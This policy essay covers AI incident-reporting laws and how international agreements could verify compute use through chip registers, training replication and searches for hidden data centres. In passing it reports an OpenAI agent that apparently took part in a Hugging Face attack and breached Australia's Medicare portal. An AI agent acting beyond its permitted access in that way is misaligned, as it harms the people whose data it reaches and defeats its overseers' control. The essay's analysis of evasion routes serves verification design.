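The incidents changed some minds. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's order in September revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, but he was running for Congress at the time, which gave him good reason to say so.

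Australia plans to go further than the American states in requiring incident reports. The Rapid Review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, with deadlines. It did not limit this to cases where someone is hurt. In November the government said it would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). Legislation is due in 2027.

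The companies have mostly welcomed the idea of a legal duty to report. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that he supported such a duty and that clear rules would spare companies from having to decide alone. A representative of Anthropic, a rival developer, said the company was open to one.

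A national law in the United States looks less likely. CSIS reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reports that Trump cancelled a plan for federal vetting of the most advanced models days before the Illinois bill moved forward.

### Who looks for what is missing

Most of these laws are better at discouraging false statements than at finding omissions. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that publishes a false test result takes a legal risk. But no state inspectors routinely repeat the test, and the company can redact trade secrets and security details as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

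Illinois's audits should be a stronger check on accuracy. An auditor with good access might also come across an unreported incident, though the audit is meant to determine whether the company complied with the law. An audit won't help with a developer that never registered.

California's compute threshold has a similar problem, since usually only the developer knows how much compute it used. The legislature seems to have recognised this, and it told the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

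The EU comes closest to having the power to deal with omissions. If the Commission learns of a model that poses systemic risk and that its developer has not notified, it can designate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to such models. Like the 2013 rule that let governments name undeclared sites in Syria, this power works only if someone already knows about what was left out.

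Employees are the most likely to know whether a developer's declarations are accurate. California protects certain employees who report risks, and lets members of the public report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to employees who use it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

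Otherwise, outsiders see what a company agrees to show them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, who agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The Medicare breach took place a week before that period began. OpenAI had already recorded the breach when the investigators published their report in late August, but had not told Australia.

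## Monitoring AI for what has not been declared

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly leave companies to report on themselves, an arrangement rival governments would hardly accept from each other. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would want to know whether the other had an undeclared data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

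According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to establish that a government had described its declared computing truthfully, that its known data centres were doing no undeclared work, and that it had no hidden data centres. Syria's declared weapons matched its list while other bombs stayed hidden, and AI inspectors who looked only at declared data centres could miss hidden ones in the same way.

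### Counting the chips

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on an estimate of Syria's arsenal before Syria declared it. An AI agreement would need a similar estimate, and chips are the easiest thing to count. Training a model also takes data and algorithms, but those are easy to copy and hide, whereas very few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

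*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to track AI chips. Every operator registers its chips and their locations, and updates the register when it sells any. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, check that a random sample of the chips is there and install security cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the register in less than a year. The main difficulty is political, because foreign inspectors would need to enter data centres, some of which are used for secret work. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI chips out of sensitive military facilities.

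Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would limit how far the chip could be from that server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government, and they expected more secure ones to take at least two years.

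Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest part of the baseline, because nobody has kept a central record of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

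Governments would also have to decide which chips to count. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 of NVIDIA's H100s, a widely used AI chip, according to Baker and colleagues. If the register left gaming cards out, a government could build a cluster from them, but including them would require inspectors to keep track of ordinary people's computers.

An inaccurate baseline should show up as a mismatch between chip makers' sales records and chip owners' declarations. The exception is chips from a secret factory, which would be missing from both sets of records, so the two would still match. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory could not currently make the most advanced chips, because the plants are too large and complex.

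### A chip balance

The next step is a material balance, which is simpler for chips than for sulfur mustard:

unaccounted for = made or imported − exported − destroyed − located

Training a model doesn't use up the chips, so a government can't explain a shortfall by saying research consumed them, as Syria did with 70 tonnes of mustard. It could still say they had broken and been thrown away. To close that loophole, inspectors would have to watch old chips being destroyed, or at least check a sample of the remains.

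Suppose a country has acquired 1,000,000 AI chips and inspectors have located 950,000 of them, which leaves 5% unaccounted for. Suppose also that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and that a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice. All these figures are illustrative. In 90 days the missing chips could perform:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

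That is more than 15 times the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25 and also above California's threshold of 10^26. An inspector who had found 95% of the chips would still have missed enough to train a model that both laws cover.

The result changes with the error in the count and with the efficiency of training. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. After two years, the same hidden chips could therefore do the work of nine times as many. The last column shows this, assuming that the trend continues:

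| Chips unaccounted for | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of the EU threshold | Equivalent after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 16 | 140 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 | 28 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.1 × 10^24 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 (0.01%) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

To rule out a secret 90-day run above the EU threshold, inspectors would have to account for all but about 3,200 of the million chips. If the developer trained for a year instead, inspectors could miss only about 800. After two years of better algorithms, about 360 missing chips could train in 90 days a model as capable as one that had once needed 3,200. The EU's threshold marks where reporting duties begin rather than where a model becomes dangerous, so an agreement might reasonably set a higher limit. But whatever the limit, the number of chips inspectors can miss will shrink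 every year.

The 5% in this example is close to a rough estimate for the world as a whole. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace many of these chips too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, a million chips could perform about 310 times as much computation as the EU threshold in 90 days. The unaccounted-for chips aren't necessarily in one hidden cluster, and many may belong to smaller companies, but a count this imprecise couldn't rule out a large secret project.

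### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors would need to know what declared AI chips were doing as well as where they were, because the same chip could run a permitted service in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Counting chips and sealing the server room would resemble what the OPCW did in Syria's depots, but a chip can keep running in a sealed room, while a sealed barrel of precursor sits unused.

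One method is to repeat small samples of the training, an approach Yonadav Shavit helped to develop in a 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data used in between, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint is a short string that doesn't reveal the file's contents but would no longer match if someone altered them. Later the inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved model at the start of each one using the declared data, and check whether they arrive at the next saved version.

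Sampling reduces the amount of computation inspectors have to repeat. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, inspectors who repeated 60 intervals chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false one, provided that they could recognise it. They might not, because chips can add numbers in varying orders and round them differently, so an honest repeat may not match exactly. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit to some extent. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might fabricate records of training it never did, and that catching this would take further tests.

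Even a perfect match proves only that the developer described one run truthfully. To look for other runs on the same chips, inspectors would add up all the declared work and compare it with the total work the chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that total from power use and other physical measurements. A hidden workload could make the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, or make the declared work take longer than it should.

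This second balance is in hours of chip time instead of chips, and small errors matter here too. Suppose inspectors can't explain 2% of what the 950,000 located chips did over 90 days. That is as much computing as 19,000 chips could do running nonstop in that time, or about six times the EU threshold. A company's false claims about how it had used its chips would be the equivalent of Syria's implausible claims about how much agent it had "used".

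Several other methods could support these two:

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Needs access, and does not reveal what the chips compute |
| Repeating samples of training | Whether the developer described a run truthfully | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Imprecise, and could require millions of devices |
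| Network taps, which record data passing between servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware, and encryption can defeat it |
| Security features in the chips | A detailed record of what each chip ran | Existing features are probably too easy to break |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of other work | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

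None of the technical methods is ready for use against a government trying hard to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that on-chip methods were at "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes. Existing chips also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student broke one of Intel's certified security modules with a laptop. If the only remedy were to replace the chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

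Separate devices are more promising because engineers can add them to existing data centres and keep them simple. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for inspectors to examine later. It covers only known clusters and explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared computing to other work.

Developers would worry about their secrets, since repeating a training run requires their code and data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard, where the inspectors' software could test the files without either side seeing them. This might satisfy a company, but an army would be harder to persuade because it would have to trust that nobody had tampered with a building full of its secrets.

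Research on these methods has received little money. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main families of devices, and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. Governments have given or pledged several times as much to the OPCW's trust fund for its Syria missions, whose inspectors use methods that mostly existed already.

### Searching for hidden data centres

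If the chip balance leaves a gap, inspectors have to look for the missing chips. Large data centres are fairly conspicuous because they need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how quickly this advantage disappears as sites get smaller:

| H100s, or equivalent, at the site | Power | Appearance from outside | Chance that satellites reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Good, if nobody has tried to hide it |
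| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10-megawatt limit with a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The limit is only a rough guide, because four sites is a small number and intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods. Deliberate concealment would also make sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

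A government with 50,000 undeclared chips could make them harder to detect by dividing them among ten sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The ten sites could then train one model together over a network. Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres by 2024. If splitting the work increased the computation needed by 30%, as Scher and Thiergart suppose in one example, the 50,000 chips could still do enough training in 90 days to reach about 12 times the EU's compute threshold.

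Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, and a government could keep a data centre out of those records by powering it with its own generators. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens of megawatts or more.

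For these reasons they recommend following chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for buildings. This seems right for new chips. If inspectors knew where every new chip went, a hidden site would have only older ones. Those would become less useful as they aged, though better algorithms would partly make up for that. But the register can't locate chips that disappeared before it began, so inspectors would still have to search for those.

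People who work on AI projects may be the best source of information about small sites. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of them might tell inspectors what they know. An agreement could give staff regular meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report violations and rewards for reporting them. It could also let staff see some of what their employer had declared, so that they could spot omissions.

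Meetings would have to be private to be of much use. In Syria, government officials sat in on the interviews. A government could also restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering. But it would need more than programmers to hide a data centre. To build one underwater, for example, it might have to hire one of the few companies that have done so before, and someone there could reveal it.

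Intelligence agencies could follow purchases, intercept messages and recruit informants without the suspect's permission. Their tips would be most useful if inspectors could act on them quickly. The 2013 decision on Syria let governments name undeclared sites, but none did. An AI agreement could reduce governments' reluctance by letting inspectors choose sites themselves. A government could then pass on a tip privately without accusing anyone.

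The clearest outside sign that a search had missed a site would be a gap in the accounting of chips. Otherwise, the first sign might be a model with abilities that the country's declared computing couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues warn that this sign might come too late, particularly if the developer used the model only internally. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun likewise revealed what years of inspections had missed.

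### Investigating a suspected breach

Chemists matched the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stockpile by its impurities. Investigators of a secret AI training run would have little physical evidence of that kind, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other. They would depend on computer logs, saved copies of the model, power records and witnesses. The suspect would control almost all of these, and could delete a log much more easily than Syria could clean a contaminated tunnel.

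An agreement would therefore need rules on keeping records, which conflict with privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might store sensitive data for only a few days if inspectors find no discrepancies. That would be far too short for some cases. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and by then the data an investigator needed might have been deleted. Keeping data longer would be cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a model's inputs and outputs for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of running it. A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to hold encrypted records themselves for a year or more and open them only when an investigation required it.

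When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for an explanation. If the answer isn't good enough, inspectors could examine the site or team more closely, then ask for access that the agreement would not normally allow. In an emergency, they could demand that the government switch off the suspected chips while they investigate. At $2 an hour per chip, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, keeping 50,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $72 million. That would be a heavy burden on an innocent company, though small compared with the harm if the danger is real. The shutdown would not affect chips that inspectors hadn't found.

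The same team should establish both what happened and who was responsible, since dividing these tasks slowed the investigations in Syria. The two questions are also hard to separate in a data centre, because the owner of the chips may have rented them to someone else. Investigators would need the owner's customer records to learn who had trained the model.

A failing investigation of an AI company would probably show the same signs as in Syria, such as missing records, witnesses who could not speak alone, and explanations that changed after each new finding. Missing records alone would prove little, since companies routinely delete data.

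### Deciding what counts as a breach

Governments would need to agree in advance how large a discrepancy to tolerate. If even honest countries typically failed to account for 5% of their chips, a 1% limit would put most of them in breach. Raising the limit to 5% would leave room for a secret run more than 15 times the EU threshold. No percentage would solve this, because the chip count isn't accurate enough.

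A better rule would use the discrepancy to decide how much access inspectors get, and reserve penalties for governments that refuse access. A gap of 0.3%, for instance, might entitle inspectors to visit any site they chose and interview staff in private. A government with nothing to hide would face some inconvenience but no penalty. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach.

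The objection is that governments also refuse access for other reasons. Harack and colleagues cite research suggesting that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked, and that foreign powers would use this to attack him. An army might refuse to show its data centres for a similar reason. One of their proposals is to put military AI chips in containers that inspectors could check and fit with monitoring equipment before the army moved them to a secret location. A government that also refused this arrangement would have a much weaker excuse.

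Someone also has to decide whether the rule has been broken. If member states vote, as they do at the OPCW, allies can protect one another and delay a decision. Syria's case took seven years to reach a first penalty. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given model would fall by a factor of about 2,000 over that time. A 90-day training run could finish before a committee began to discuss it. An AI agreement would need deadlines of days or weeks, and some consequences should take effect unless members vote to stop them. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention already go ahead unless members vote to stop them.

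A more drastic option is to build enforcement into the chips. Each chip would need a new digital licence from time to time and would slow down or stop without one. This could disable even chips that inspectors had never located. But it would require secure new chips, and whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's computers in a dispute. Baker and colleagues report proposals to require several parties to approve any shutdown, which would make abuse harder but could bring back the deadlock.

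### Correcting honest mistakes

Any register of a million chips will contain mistakes. Companies go bankrupt, sell old servers or count the same delivery twice, as Syria counted one production facility twice in 2013. If every correction brought a penalty, a company that found 40 extra chips in a storeroom would have good reason not to report them.

The Convention's rule on late discoveries treats accidental omissions and deliberate concealment alike. An AI agreement could distinguish them by when a government corrects its declaration. Governments might have six months after joining to correct anything without penalty. After that, a government could still declare missing chips without penalty if it did so before inspectors asked about them and could explain where the chips had been and what they had been used for. A correction made only after inspectors had found the chips would count against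 the government.

Baker and colleagues mention a useful institution from earlier arms control, a permanent commission in which experts from both sides deal with misunderstandings and technical violations before they lead to accusations. In Syria, the same OPCW team helped to improve the declaration and tested it. It would be better to give these jobs to different people, so that an AI company could ask for advice without giving evidence to its investigators.

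If corrections carry no penalty, a cheating government could use them to admit things gradually, as Syria did. Inspectors could watch for this by recording whether each correction came before or after they asked about the issue. If nearly all the corrections followed questions, the government probably wasn't searching very hard.

### How well the comparison holds

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI, calling it one of the strongest examples of a global regime. It argues that the Convention and the OPCW manage to govern the chemicals and factories behind chemical weapons even though many of them, like AI chips, have peaceful uses. It adds that the model works even where a country could easily conceal production. Syria hid bombs for years and attacked mostly with chlorine, which counts against that last claim.

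*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the OPCW's authority to carry out challenge inspections among the powers that have been crucial to making arms agreements effective. But no government has ever requested such an inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some states from cheating, though it evidently did not deter Assad. A right to inspect AI would likewise achieve little if using it were so awkward that nobody did.

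Others take nuclear inspection as their model. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip register to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep. AI chips are closer to nuclear materials than to chemicals in one respect. Few organisations can make either advanced chips or bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can start with the producers. Many of the chemicals used to make Syria's weapons, including the isopropanol for its sarin, were much easier to obtain.

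Harack and colleagues raise a doubt about all such comparisons. Governments agreed to give up chemical and biological weapons when the great powers had nuclear weapons to rely on. Harack and colleagues mention, without fully accepting, a pessimistic reading of this history in which no agreement has ever significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. If governments come to see advanced AI as such a technology, better inspection methods may not be enough to make them sign. Harack and colleagues also note that the Convention took decades to negotiate, partly because states wouldn't agree to it until they had worked out how to verify it.

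There are also practical differences between chips and chemicals, and they don't all point the same way:

| | Chemical weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Many companies can make the ingredients | Very few companies can make the chips |
| Size | A small workshop or store can matter | Large data centres are visible, but small ones can work together |
| Peaceful uses | Many for chlorine and some precursors, none for a filled sarin bomb | Almost everything an AI chip does |
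| Evidence of past activity | Traces can last for years | Mostly records that the owner can delete |
| Quantity needed | Roughly constant | Falls every year |
| Elimination | Destroying the agent removes it for good | Destroying the chips leaves copies of the model |

AI chips pose the same problem for inspectors as chlorine, since finding them doesn't reveal what their owner intends. The problem is worse with chips in one way, because a developer can switch a chip from translating documents to training a forbidden model without physically modifying it, while an air force has to modify a chlorine cylinder before dropping it from a helicopter.

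The largest difference is that a finished AI model is a file that can be copied. A government could surrender the model and all the chips that trained it, yet keep a copy on a few disks. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on how chips run existing models would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster. The best time to catch a forbidden model is therefore during training, when the developer needs thousands of chips at once.

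A developer determined to cheat could also divide the work between hidden and declared sites. The same paper describes a developer that does forbidden research on a small hidden cluster, then does the large training run openly on monitored chips because it needs the computing power. The run might look ordinary to inspectors. The paper suggests reviewing declared training for unfamiliar methods, which could expose the undeclared research, but only if the inspectors understood the work well enough to notice what was new in it.
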